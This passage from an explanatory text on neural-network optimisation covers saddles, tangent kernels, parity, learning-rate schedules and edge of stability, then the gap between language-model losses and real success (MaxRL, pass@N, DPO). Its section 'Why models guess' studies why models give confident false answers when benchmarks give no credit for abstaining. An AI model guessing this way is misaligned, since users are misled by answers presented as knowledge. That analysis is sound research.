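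How much a saddle delays training depends on its shape. In the two-weight network of the last section, the loss $0.25\,(w_1w_2-1)^2$ has a saddle at $(0,0)$. Near it, gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 multiplies two equal weights by about 1.05 per step. Descent takes about 130 steps to get from $(0.001, 0.001)$ to $(0.5, 0.5)$, and starting a thousand times closer to the saddle adds only about 140 steps. Descent converges to the saddle only if it starts on the line $w_1=-w_2$, and a little noise in the gradients is enough to push it off that line.

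The region around zero is much flatter when three weights are multiplied together. Near zero, each step adds only about $0.05w^2$ to each of three equal weights $w$, so leaving the region takes about 20,000 steps if the weights start at 0.001 and 20 million if they start at 0.000001. Adding layers can therefore create long plateaus even where there are no bad minima. Designers avoid the worst plateaus by carefully choosing the scale of the initial weights and by adding connections that skip layers.

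### More weights than examples

A convex loss is close to its minimum wherever its gradient is small and the minimum is not too far away. With enough weights, a network can have a similar property without being convex. Let $f$ be the vector of the network's outputs on $n$ training examples, $y$ the vector of targets, and $L=\frac12\|f-y\|^2$ the loss. Let $J$ be the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the outputs with respect to the weights. The gradient of the loss is $J^{\mathsf T}(f-y)$, so

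$$\|\nabla L\|^2 = (f-y)^{\mathsf T}JJ^{\mathsf T}(f-y) \;\ge\; 2\lambda L,$$

where $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $JJ^{\mathsf T}$. As long as $\lambda$ stays above some positive value, there are no bad local minima or saddles along the way, and gradient descent with small enough steps reduces the loss exponentially fast. But $\lambda$ can be positive only if the network has at least as many weights as there are examples.

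Very wide networks keep $\lambda$ positive because $J$ barely changes during training. Consider a linear network with $m$ hidden units that computes

$$f(x) = \frac1{\sqrt m}\sum_{i=1}^m a_ib_i\,x,$$

where every weight starts at $+1$ or $-1$. To raise the slope by 1, a gradient step changes each weight by about $1/(2\sqrt m)$, which is 0.25 for four hidden units and 0.005 for 10,000. The only nonlinear part of the effect comes from multiplying the change in $a_i$ by the change in $b_i$. It contributes at most 0.125 to the slope with four units and 0.0025 with 10,000.

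In the limit of infinite width, the network therefore behaves like its linear approximation around the initial weights $w_0$,

$$f(x;w) \approx f(x;w_0) + \nabla_w f(x;w_0)\cdot(w-w_0).$$

This is a linear model whose fixed features are the gradients at the random starting point, so a loss that is convex in the model's output is also convex in the weights. Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler described this limit in 2018. They called the inner product of two inputs' gradients the neural tangent kernel, because training the infinitely wide network amounts to using a kernel machine with that kernel. The theory explains how a nonconvex problem can be easy to solve, but it describes a network that doesn't learn features. If it accurately described LeCun's convolutional network, training would have barely changed the 100 features that made the support vector machine so accurate.

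### A task that requires learned features

A simple task shows how much worse a fixed kernel can do. Suppose an input consists of 100 numbers, each $+1$ or $-1$ at random, and the label is the product of two of them. The learner doesn't know which of the 4,950 possible pairs determines the label.

Since a kernel machine trained on $m$ examples only learns how to weight $m$ fixed features, its output lies in a space of $m$ dimensions. The 4,950 possible products are uncorrelated with one another, like perpendicular axes, and a space of $m$ dimensions can't lie close to more than about $m$ perpendicular axes. Averaged over the possible pairs, the squared error is therefore at least

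$$1-\frac{m}{4950}.$$

With 1,000 examples, the bound on the error is 0.80, while always predicting zero gives an error of 1. The bound holds for every fixed kernel, including the neural tangent kernel of a network of any depth. The number of examples a kernel machine needs grows like $d^2$, where $d$ is the number of inputs.

Margalit Glasgow proved in 2023 that stochastic gradient descent on an ordinary two-layer ReLU network learns this task from a number of examples that grows only linearly in $d$, up to logarithmic factors. The hidden units first find the two relevant inputs and then fit the labels. The theorem gives only a growth rate, so it doesn't guarantee that 1,000 examples are enough for 100 inputs.

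Other theories of wide networks allow features to change. In the mean-field limit, the output is an average over the hidden units instead of a sum divided by $\sqrt m$, so the weights have to move further. The loss is convex in the distribution of hidden units, as in the infinite networks of the last section. Lénaïc Chizat and Francis Bach showed in 2018 that, under certain conditions, gradient descent can reach the global minimum in this limit, but they didn't bound how long it takes.

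### Convex theory and learning-rate schedules

The tangent-kernel argument for convexity doesn't apply to networks of practical size, because they learn features. Yet formulas from convex optimisation predict how their loss falls. The evidence comes mostly from learning-rate schedules, which set the step size at each point in training.

Let $M$ be the sum of the step sizes over $T$ steps and $\omega_t$ the share of that sum used at step $t$. As before, $R$ is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones and $G$ bounds the size of the gradients. For a convex loss, the expected gap between the final loss and the minimum is at most

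$$\frac{R^2}{2M} + \frac{G^2M}{2}\,C, \qquad C = \omega_T + \sum_{k=1}^{T-1}\frac{\omega_k^2}{\omega_{k+1}+\dots+\omega_T}.$$

Large steps near the end are harmful because little movement remains to correct them. With the best choice of $M$, the bound is $RG\sqrt C$. The table gives its value for a run of 10,000 steps.

| Schedule | Bound, in units of $RG/\sqrt T$ |
|---|---|
| Constant | 3.28 |
| Constant, then falling to zero over the last 20% | 2.16 |
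| Cosine (a smooth fall to zero) | 2.06 |
| Linear decay to zero | 2.00 |

The second schedule, usually after a short warmup, is called warmup-stable-decay, or WSD. Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, compared this theory with the training of language models. When the step size starts to fall in WSD, both the loss of a real model and the bound drop suddenly. Even a simple loss can show this drop. If we minimise $|w|$ with a constant step of 0.1, $w$ can end up jumping between 0.05 and $-0.05$ forever, and the loss falls further only when the steps shrink.

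The theory also predicts that the best peak learning rate is proportional to $1/\sqrt T$, so a rate tuned for a short run is too high for a longer one. Schaipp and colleagues extended training runs of models with 124 million and 210 million parameters from 50,000 steps to 100,000 and 200,000. Lowering the rate by the factor the theory gave reduced the final loss by about 0.01. Without lowering the rate, they would have had to train about 6% to 7% longer to get the same reduction.

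Bu, Xu and Mao (2026), in *Convex Dominance in Deep Learning I*, tested the theory on a larger scale, in 240 training runs of language models with 0.1 billion to 7 billion parameters. When the peak learning rate was scaled by $1/\sqrt T$, the final loss was close to a constant plus a multiple of $1/\sqrt T$. The rule extrapolated to runs about 80 times longer and models 70 times larger than those used to fit it. *Universal scaling law* (2026) uses the same peak-rate scaling to align the loss curves of models of different sizes.

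In *ScheduleFree+* (2026), Defazio replaced the decaying learning-rate schedule with a running average of the weights. The oldest convex guarantees apply to such an average. When he trained a 500-million-parameter model on 500 billion tokens, a $1/\sqrt t$ curve fitted to a tenth of the run predicted the rest almost exactly. On very long runs with a 120-million-parameter model, averaging reached the same loss as linear decay in 31% less training time, but it had no clear advantage on short runs.

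Not every prediction from convex theory has worked. Ma and Chen (2026), in *WSqD*, tried lowering the peak learning rate for the extended part of a run, as Schaipp and colleagues had done, and found no improvement with a model of 213 million parameters. Another schedule derived from the theory, in which the rate falls like $1/\sqrt t$ before a final linear decay, reached the same loss as WSD with up to 10% less computation. A similar schedule with an exponent fitted to experiments did slightly better still.

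The bound also ranks cosine ahead of WSD, but Graldi, Orvieto and Koloskova (2026), in *From Learning Rates to Rotational Schedules*, found that WSD gave a lower loss with standard optimisers at both 124 million and 720 million parameters. They attribute the mismatch to normalisation layers, which cancel the size of the weights so that only their direction matters. In plain gradient descent, a step of size $s$ turns a weight vector of length $\|w\|$ by an angle proportional to $s/\|w\|^2$. The weights grow during training, so they turn more and more slowly even at a constant learning rate. When Graldi and colleagues replaced the learning rate in the bound with the predicted rotation, the bound ranked the schedules correctly.

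Their correction also rules out the simplest explanation for the theory's success, that the loss is convex. If the size of the weights doesn't matter, the loss takes all its values on a sphere and so has an upper limit. A convex function with an upper limit over the whole space is constant, so no useful loss of this kind can be convex. Graldi and colleagues instead assume convexity along the shortest paths on part of a sphere, but don't claim that this holds for real networks.

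### Convexity along the path

The theory may need much less than a convex loss. The main step in the earlier proof of the $1/\sqrt T$ rate uses convexity only to show that

$$L(w_t) - L(w^*) \;\le\; \nabla L(w_t)\cdot(w_t-w^*)$$

at the points $w_t$ that training visits. This is enough to bound the average loss over the run. The proof then uses convexity again to show that the loss at the averaged weights is no higher than that average. For the bound on the final loss, Bu and colleagues point out that convexity everywhere isn't necessary if the same inequality also holds between pairs of points on the path. In the two-weight example, if training moves along the line $w_1=w_2$ towards $(1,1)$, the inequality for $w^*$ fails near the saddle at zero but holds from the moment both weights pass one third. The loss is still curving downwards there, and it doesn't start to curve upwards along the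 path until the weights reach 0.58.

Real training may be similar. Bu and colleagues cite measurements in which the loss curves strongly downwards in many directions at the start, but upward curvature soon dominates. In their own runs, the predictions became accurate after about 2,500 steps. They fit $R$ and $G$ to the observed losses instead of measuring distances and gradients, so the accurate predictions are weaker evidence for the inequality than they may seem. Neither they nor Schaipp and colleagues can explain why the convex formula fits.

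### The edge of stability

The curvature of real networks also behaves differently from that of ordinary convex examples. If the loss is $\frac12\lambda w^2$, a step of size $s$ multiplies $w$ by $1-s\lambda$, so gradient descent diverges when the curvature $\lambda$ is above $2/s$. For a step size of 0.01, the limit is 200. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports that when networks use the whole training set at every step, the sharpness, which is the largest curvature in any direction, rises during training until it reaches $2/s$. It then stays near that value while the loss goes up and down from step to step but falls in the long run. Reducing the step size makes the sharpness rise again until it reaches the new limit.

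The two-weight example shows how a network can avoid diverging. Every point with $w_1w_2=1$ has zero loss, but the sharpness there is $\frac12(w_1^2+w_2^2)$, which is 1 at $(1,1)$ and 8.03 at $(4,0.25)$. Each step of gradient descent changes the imbalance between the weights by an exact factor:

$$w_1^2-w_2^2 \;\to\; (w_1^2-w_2^2)\Big(1-\tfrac{s^2}{4}(w_1w_2-1)^2\Big).$$

With a step size of 0.25, the sharpness limit is 8, so descent that starts near $(4,0.25)$ can't converge there and begins to oscillate. The oscillations make the weights more balanced, which lowers the sharpness until it is below 8 and descent can converge. A quadratic loss has the same curvature everywhere, so it has no flatter minimum for descent to reach.

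*Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) notes that sharpness often ends well below the limit in simple problems of this kind, but just under it in networks. The paper constructs a simple function whose sharpness also ends just under the limit and proves why. Explaining the rise in sharpness is harder. According to *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026), earlier theories describe how training regulates itself near the limit but not why it gets there from an arbitrary start. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) finds that sharpness rises only if it both starts below a level characteristic of the model and has room to increase at the chosen learning rate.

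These findings are consistent with the convex bounds for schedules, because those bounds hold even when the loss has sharp corners or unlimited curvature. But the bounds only describe how the step size affects progress on a given loss function. They don't explain why a network moves to regions where the curvature suits its step size.

### Where gradient training fails

Gradient descent still fails on some tasks that other algorithms solve easily. The standard example is parity, where the input is a string of $n$ bits, written as $+1$ and $-1$, and the label is the product of an unknown subset of them. Gaussian elimination finds the subset from little more than $n$ examples.

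Under squared loss, the gradient with respect to a weight $w$ depends on the labels only through the average of $y\,\partial f/\partial w$. The $2^n$ possible subsets produce labels that are uncorrelated with one another. By the same counting that limits kernel machines, the squares of these averages over all subsets add up to at most the average of $(\partial f/\partial w)^2$. For 30 bits, the part of the gradient that indicates the right subset is typically about 1/33,000 of the size of $\partial f/\partial w$. Detecting such a small signal against the sampling noise would take about a billion examples per step. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir and Shaked Shammah proved a general result of this kind in 2017, and in their experiments networks trained on 30-bit parities did no better than chance.

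The product of two inputs out of 100 is also a parity, but there are only 4,950 such pairs, so the signal is large enough for a network to find. Long parities are hard to learn because the number of candidates grows exponentially. Shamir proved in 2018 that gradient methods have the same difficulty when the label is a rapidly oscillating wave in an unknown direction.

A convex loss with any manageable set of fixed features also fails on long parities, so nonconvexity isn't the cause. Noam Wies, Yoav Levine and Amnon Shashua proved in 2022 that networks can learn parity efficiently if the training data also contain the intermediate results, such as the parity of the relevant bits read so far. Each step then depends on only a couple of bits, and the gradient provides a usable signal.

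## Where does the mismatch appear in language models?

A language model computes a logit for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next in a text. If $z_k$ is the logit of token $k$ and the text actually continues with token $y$, the cross-entropy is

$$-z_y + \log\sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

This loss is convex in the logits, because its first term is linear and the logarithm of a sum of exponentials is convex. It isn't convex in the network's weights, because the logits depend on products of weights from many layers. Gradient descent still works well, as it does for other large networks. But users want correct answers and finished tasks, which the loss measures only indirectly.

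Cross-entropy counts every token equally, but most tokens have little influence on whether a task succeeds. Suppose an answer has 50 tokens, and a single digit decides whether it is right. Model A gives the correct digit a probability of 0.6 and each of the other tokens 0.9, while Model B gives the digit 0.4 and the other tokens 0.95. B has the lower average cross-entropy, 0.069 compared with 0.113 for A, but it gets the digit right only 40% of the time, compared with 60% for A.

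### Does a lower loss mean better answers?

When language models differ a lot in loss, the ones with lower loss usually also do better on benchmarks. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compares models of several sizes, trained with different strategies for making limited data go further. In its plot of mean accuracy on five benchmarks against loss on held-out text, all the runs fall on one curve. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on a similar result from Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025), who found that models trained on the same data have the same abilities if they reach the same loss, even when they differ in size, architecture or tokenizer.

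The relationship between pretraining loss and performance is much less regular for individual tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that on only 18 of them did performance improve smoothly and predictably as pretraining loss fell. On the other 28, performance got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or was too noisy to show a clear trend. Comparisons between models also depended on the text used to measure the loss. On a test of conversational question answering, models trained on one collection of web text seemed to improve faster than models trained on another when the loss was measured on web pages, but more slowly when it was measured on program code.

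Some of this irregularity is noise. One reading-comprehension task showed no trend across models with similar losses, but did show one across models with a wider range of losses. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), every method of augmenting the training text beat the baseline in mean accuracy, but the method with the lowest loss wasn't the most accurate. For the 150-million-parameter models in that experiment, a difference of 0.05 in loss corresponded to only one or two percentage points of accuracy, too little to rank the methods reliably.

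*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) gets smoother trends by replacing accuracy with the bits per byte a model needs to encode the correct answer. But this measure is itself a log loss, so its close agreement with pretraining loss is weaker evidence about the performance users get. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicts task scores directly from training compute, without using the loss.

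Held-out loss is also a useful but imperfect guide to answer quality in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to particular tasks. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports rank correlations of $-0.38$ to $-0.88$ between loss and judged quality, so lower loss went with better answers, though sometimes only loosely. A 2023 study found models with identical loss but different accuracy, and attributed the difference to how flat the loss was around each model's weights. In the 2026 paper's fine-tuning experiments, flatness didn't reliably predict which of two models with equal loss was better.

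The pretrained model with the lowest loss is not always the best one to fine-tune. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with different amounts of weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, and then fine-tuned them. The table shows which setting gave the lowest pretraining loss and which gave the best average result on six reasoning tasks after fine-tuning.

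| Model | Training tokens per parameter | Weight decay with lowest loss | Weight decay with best final results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In four of the five cases, the model with the lowest loss was not the best one to train further. Han and colleagues suggest that stronger weight decay makes a model easier to adapt because it reduces overfitting and makes the model's internal features easier to separate with a linear rule. Even among models trained on the same data, as those in each row were, the correspondence between loss and ability doesn't extend to what a model can do after further training.

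### The gradient of success

If users care about success, a developer could try to maximise its probability directly. Let this probability be $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is a score that training can change. Then

$$\frac{dp}{dz} = p\,(1-p), \qquad \frac{d\log p}{dz} = 1-p.$$

At $p = 0.001$, the derivative of $p$ with respect to $z$ is 0.000999, while that of $\log p$ is 0.999, a thousand times as large. With a step size of 0.1, raising $p$ from 0.001 to 0.5 takes about 80 steps of gradient ascent on $\log p$, and about 10,000 on $p$. $-\log p$ is the logistic loss of $z$. It is convex and never below the failure rate $1-p$, an S-shaped curve that is almost flat when success is rare.

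The log-probability of the correct answer, $\log p$, is easy to compute if the answer is one of four letters. If the model reasons before it answers, a huge number of texts can lead to the correct answer, and $p$ is the sum of their probabilities. Ordinary cross-entropy training avoids this sum by having the model imitate one written solution. Someone has to supply that solution, and the loss penalizes probability placed on any other solution, even a correct one.

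Reinforcement learning on checkable rewards needs only a way to check the result. The model writes several solutions to each problem, a program checks their final answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. The average reward is the success rate, so this method optimises the true loss and rewards any solution that reaches the right answer. But it learns little from hard problems. If each solution succeeds with probability $p = 0.001$ and the model writes 16, there is a 98.4% chance that all of them are wrong and the problem contributes nothing to the gradient.

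### Between expected reward and likelihood

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) connects the two objectives through pass@$k$, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right, which is $1-(1-p)^k$. The logarithm of $p$ has the expansion

$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k},$$

and each term is minus the probability that $k$ samples all fail, divided by $k$. The gradient of $\log p$ is therefore the gradient of pass@1, plus half the gradient of pass@2, plus a third of the gradient of pass@3, and so on. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. If we keep $T$ terms and add them up, the gradient is

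$$\frac{1-(1-p)^T}{p}\,\nabla p.$$

The fraction is the weight that a problem gets relative to ordinary reinforcement learning.

| Success probability | Expected reward ($T=1$) | $T=16$ | Likelihood ($T=\infty$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 15.9 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 8.1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.0 | 2 |

The paper's method, MaxRL, gets these weights by changing one line of a standard program. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the gradients of the log-probabilities of the successful samples and divides by the number of samples, $N$. MaxRL divides the same sum by the number of successes. This average exists only when at least one sample succeeds, which has probability $1-(1-p)^N$, and it is then an unbiased estimate of the gradient of $\log p$. Multiplying that gradient by this probability gives exactly the gradient above with $T=N$. Taking more samples therefore reduces noise and also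 brings the objective closer to likelihood.

In the paper's experiments, MaxRL did at least as well as existing methods on every model and task. On mathematical problems with a perfect checker, sampling at test time was up to 20 times more efficient with MaxRL than with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method.

With a limited number of samples, MaxRL still gives rarely solved problems much less weight than likelihood would. With 16 samples, it shrinks the likelihood gradient to 1.6% of its size at $p = 0.001$ but leaves it almost unchanged at $p = 0.5$. *SERA* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compensates by drawing more samples for the harder problems. With the same total number of samples, models trained this way solved more maze and mathematics problems than models trained with MaxRL when given several attempts.

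Getting closer to likelihood isn't always an improvement. *RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) studies a family of objectives that weight each problem by $p^{-\gamma}$. Setting $\gamma=0$ gives expected reward, $\gamma=1$ gives likelihood, and larger values emphasise hard problems even more. The paper gives a formula for how much a small update of fixed length improves the test score, assuming that progress on one problem doesn't affect the others. If the score is pass@1 and we ignore sampling noise, the formula implies that $\gamma=0$ is best, as expected, because the gradient of a quantity is the direction in which it rises fastest. The advantage of likelihood appears only over many steps, when problems that contributed almost nothing at first become solvable.

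Noise is another reason not to weight hard problems too heavily. If only one of 32 samples is right, the size of the update depends on a single lucky answer. Expected reward multiplies that answer's gradient by 1/32, MaxRL by 1, and the objective with $\gamma=2$ by 16.5. Zheng concludes that the best $\gamma$ depends on the test score, the noise and how easily each problem's success rate can change. The analysis is theoretical, so it doesn't measure how much a good choice of $\gamma$ would improve a real training run.

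Reinforcement learning and cross-entropy also differ in the text they learn from, and this may matter more than the loss. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) describes an experiment that saved every answer a model produced during a reinforcement learning run, right or wrong. A fresh copy of the original model then trained on these answers by ordinary cross-entropy, in their original order and without reward labels. The copy followed the original run's learning curve and reached about the same pass@$k$ at the end. The same happened with two other reinforcement learning methods. Imitating the answers was enough because they contained more successes as the first model improved. Reinforcement learning was still needed to produce the answers, but the experiment shows that cross-entropy can teach a model to succeed when the share of successes in its training data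 rises over time.

### Many samples and one right answer

When a program can check answers, as with software tests or a proof checker, a user can sample many answers and keep one that passes. The relevant measure is then pass@$N$ for a large $N$, which can rank models differently from the success rate of a single answer.

Suppose one model solves every problem with probability 0.2, and another always gives the right answer to 40% of problems and a wrong answer to the rest. With one sample per problem, the second model solves twice as many. The first is ahead at three samples, and with ten it solves $1-0.8^{10}$, or 89%, of the problems, while the second still solves 40%.

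In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) observed this reversal in training. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B with cross-entropy loss on 12,000 competition mathematics problems, asking for the answer without any reasoning. The table gives the share of 500 test problems for which at least one sample was right.

| Passes through the training data | 1 sample | 16 samples | 256 samples | About 4,000 samples |
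|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

More training made a single answer more likely to be right but worsened results when many answers were sampled. Chen, Raventós and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. As training continued, the model assigned an increasingly high probability to its most likely answer on test problems. When that answer was wrong, as it often was, repeated sampling mostly produced the same mistake.

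Such certainty doesn't improve cross-entropy on new problems. In the example with two models, the certain model has an infinite log loss on 60% of the problems, while the other has a loss of only 1.61 on each. But training minimises the loss on the training problems, where a model that has learned the answers can be both certain and right, and its confidence then carries over to problems it hasn't seen. Similarly, the image classifier of Soudry and colleagues made fewer errors on held-out images as its log loss on them rose. In the language model, easy training problems did the most damage. Near the end of the first pass, further training on the easiest ones already made the test results for large $N$ worse.

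The proposed remedy is to train on the log-probability that at least one of $N$ samples is right, using the loss

$$-\log\big(1-(1-p)^N\big).$$

For $N = 256$, the gradient of this loss is 88% as large as cross-entropy's when the correct answer has a probability of 0.001, 21% at 0.01 and practically zero at 0.1. Once a few hundred samples are almost sure to include the correct answer, making it more likely barely reduces the loss. In the experiments, the new loss limited overconfidence and improved results at large $N$ on mathematics problems and formal proofs. But the user has to choose $N$ in advance, and a model trained for 256 samples is a poor choice for someone who will read only one answer.

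Log loss can also make a model look worse than it is for this purpose. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different measure, called coverage. It is the probability that a response drawn from the data is at least $N$ times less likely under the model than under the data distribution. When this probability is small and good responses are common enough in the data, $N$ samples from the model will usually include a good response.

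For example, suppose a response should appear once in a thousand times. It has a 61% chance of being absent from a set of 500 examples, and if it is absent, a model that learns its frequency from that set will give it a probability of zero. This one response makes the expected log loss infinite but leaves only 0.1% of cases uncovered. Log loss averages the size of the model's errors on a logarithmic scale, while coverage counts only the errors too large for $N$ samples to overcome.

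Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that next-token training tends to improve coverage, and that coverage can approach its ideal value with less data than cross-entropy requires. This helps explain why a surrogate so loosely tied to success works as well as it does. But in a task that required reasoning about graphs, the model's fit to the data kept improving during training while its coverage sometimes got worse, and coverage was the better predictor of pass@$N$ at large $N$. They therefore propose choosing among saved versions of a model with a tournament based on estimates of coverage, instead of picking the one with the lowest loss.

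### Why models guess

Sampling again doesn't help users who can't check the answers, and for them a wrong answer can be worse than no answer. Language models often produce plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations originate in pretraining and persist because of how tests are scored.

A sentence that begins "Her birthday is" nearly always continues with a date. If the woman doesn't appear in the training data, the prediction with the lowest expected log loss gives each date a probability of about 1/365. But a program that generates text has to choose a single date, and it will be wrong 99.7% of the time.

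Kalai and colleagues turn the language model into a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability, then test the classifier on an equal mixture of true statements and random false ones. They prove that the language model's rate of false statements must be at least about twice the classifier's error rate if false statements greatly outnumber true ones and the model is calibrated. If the facts follow no pattern, no classifier can do well on those it hasn't seen. For such facts, the rate of hallucination after pretraining should be at least about the share that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gave an earlier version of the argument.

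The proof uses log loss to argue that the model will be calibrated. If the statements above the threshold had too much or too little total probability, rescaling their probabilities would lower the cross-entropy, so training tends to remove such errors. A model could avoid ever outputting a falsehood by looking up answers in a fixed list and otherwise outputting "I don't know", but it would be badly calibrated as a model of text and its cross-entropy would be higher than necessary. Kalai and colleagues therefore conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only in models that have had no training after pretraining.

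Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but this would usually lower its test scores. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine give no credit for "I don't know". They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold $t$, and that a wrong answer should cost $t/(1-t)$ points. A model with a probability $p$ of being right then expects to score

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

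by answering and zero by abstaining, so it should answer only if $p$ is above $t$. With a threshold of 90%, a mistake costs nine points, and answering with 80% confidence loses one point on average. (For a threshold of 75% the paper prints a penalty of two points, but the formula gives three.)

The same incentive applies directly in reinforcement learning when only correct answers earn a reward. Switching from expected reward to likelihood wouldn't help, because both count only correct answers.

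Scoring is probably only one cause of overconfidence in language models. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the argument about scoring but lists other causes. Fine-tuning can concentrate a model's probability on fewer answers, human raters may reward confident replies, correct or not, and language models used as judges tend to favour longer answers, even ones with errors. Models also lack a reliable way to distinguish missing knowledge from real ambiguity in a question. Some of these problems would remain even if every benchmark were scored differently.

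One measure of guessing is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it doesn't answer correctly. Comparing this rate across models can't show why they guess, because the models also differ in training data, size and later training.

One could test whether scoring is a cause of wrong answers by training the same model twice and changing only the reward for abstaining. The experiment with moderate rewards for "I don't know" did roughly this and found fewer wrong answers, which supports the argument that scoring matters.

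The rate of guessing also differs from the share of all answers that are wrong, because it covers only the questions the model doesn't answer correctly. A model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrong on 12 of the other 20 has a rate of 60%. A model that answers 40 correctly and guesses wrong on 15 of the other 60 has a rate of only 25%, but it makes three more errors.

### Learning from preferences

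For many requests, such as writing a polite letter, no program can check whether an answer is right, so developers collect pairs of answers and ask people which they prefer. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a separate model to predict these preferences and uses its output as the reward. In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the pairs directly.

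Let $\pi(a)$ be the probability the model gives to answer $a$, and $\pi_0(a)$ the probability under the reference model from which training starts. If people prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$, the reward margin is

$$m = \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)} - \log\frac{\pi(b)}{\pi_0(b)}\right),$$

where a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference. The DPO loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, the logistic loss again. It is convex in the margin but not in the network's weights.

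*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the classical theory of surrogates to the logistic loss used in direct preference optimization. The corresponding true loss is the share of pairs in which the margin has the wrong sign. The logistic loss is calibrated for the true loss, with the same square-root bound as in ordinary classification.

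However, a positive margin means only that the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the other answer's has risen since training began, so the model may still be more likely to produce the other answer. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a probability of 1% and the other answer 4%, and training changes these to 2% and 3%. With $\beta=1$, the margin is 0.98 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.32, but the model still produces the worse answer more often. The loss can also fall when both answers become less likely. If the probabilities change to 0.5% and 0.1% instead, the loss is 0.05, although the preferred answer is half as likely as before training.

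Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, work out how low the loss must be before the model ranks a pair correctly by probability. If the reference model favours the worse answer by a factor of $e^c$, the loss has to fall to

$$\log(1+e^{-\beta c}).$$

For the pair above, this threshold is 0.22. A large initial error requires a much lower loss, and training may stop long before reaching it. Chen, Malladi and colleagues trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters. At its lowest validation loss, the model correctly ranked fewer than 10% of the pairs it had initially misranked. Most of the reduction in loss came from widening the margin on pairs that were already ranked correctly.

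They also tested four publicly available models trained with DPO or RLHF. On one set of preferences, these models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in only 40% to 42% of pairs, or 53% to 54% after an adjustment for length. The adjustment matters because length lowers an answer's probability regardless of its quality. By their calculation, a model that minimised the objective perfectly would typically have ranked more than 90% of the pairs correctly, so the main problem was that training ended far from the minimum.

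Better ranking accuracy didn't always mean better answers either. The researchers measured how often another language model preferred the trained model's own answers to those of a baseline. Early in training, this win rate rose with the ranking accuracy. Later it fell, while the ranking accuracy and the loss on held-out pairs were still improving. The researchers speculate that widening the margins too far damages the writing ability the model acquired in pretraining.

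DPO can also fail at the exact minimum of its loss, even with unlimited, noise-free preference data. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows this with three answers that have rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The model has one adjustable weight $\theta$ and gives the answers probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It starts at $\theta=0$, where all three are equally likely and the average reward is 2. Increasing $\theta$ makes the first answer more likely and the second, the best one, less likely.

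If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third answers, DPO learns that the first is better and increases $\theta$. With $\beta=10$, it ends at about $\theta=0.1$, where the best answer is now the least likely of the three and the average reward falls to 1.97. RLHF with the true rewards would move to about $\theta=-0.05$ and raise the average to 2.02. If the other two kinds of comparison are equally common, DPO moves in the wrong direction once comparisons between the first and third answers make up more than about 65% of the data.

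As with the linear predictors earlier, the surrogate does harm here because the model can't represent the best solution. Real language models can't adjust the probability of every possible answer independently either, even with billions of weights. The proposed remedy, AuxDPO, adds variables to the loss that absorb some of what the model can't represent. In tests on language models, it agreed with held-out human preferences more often than DPO did.

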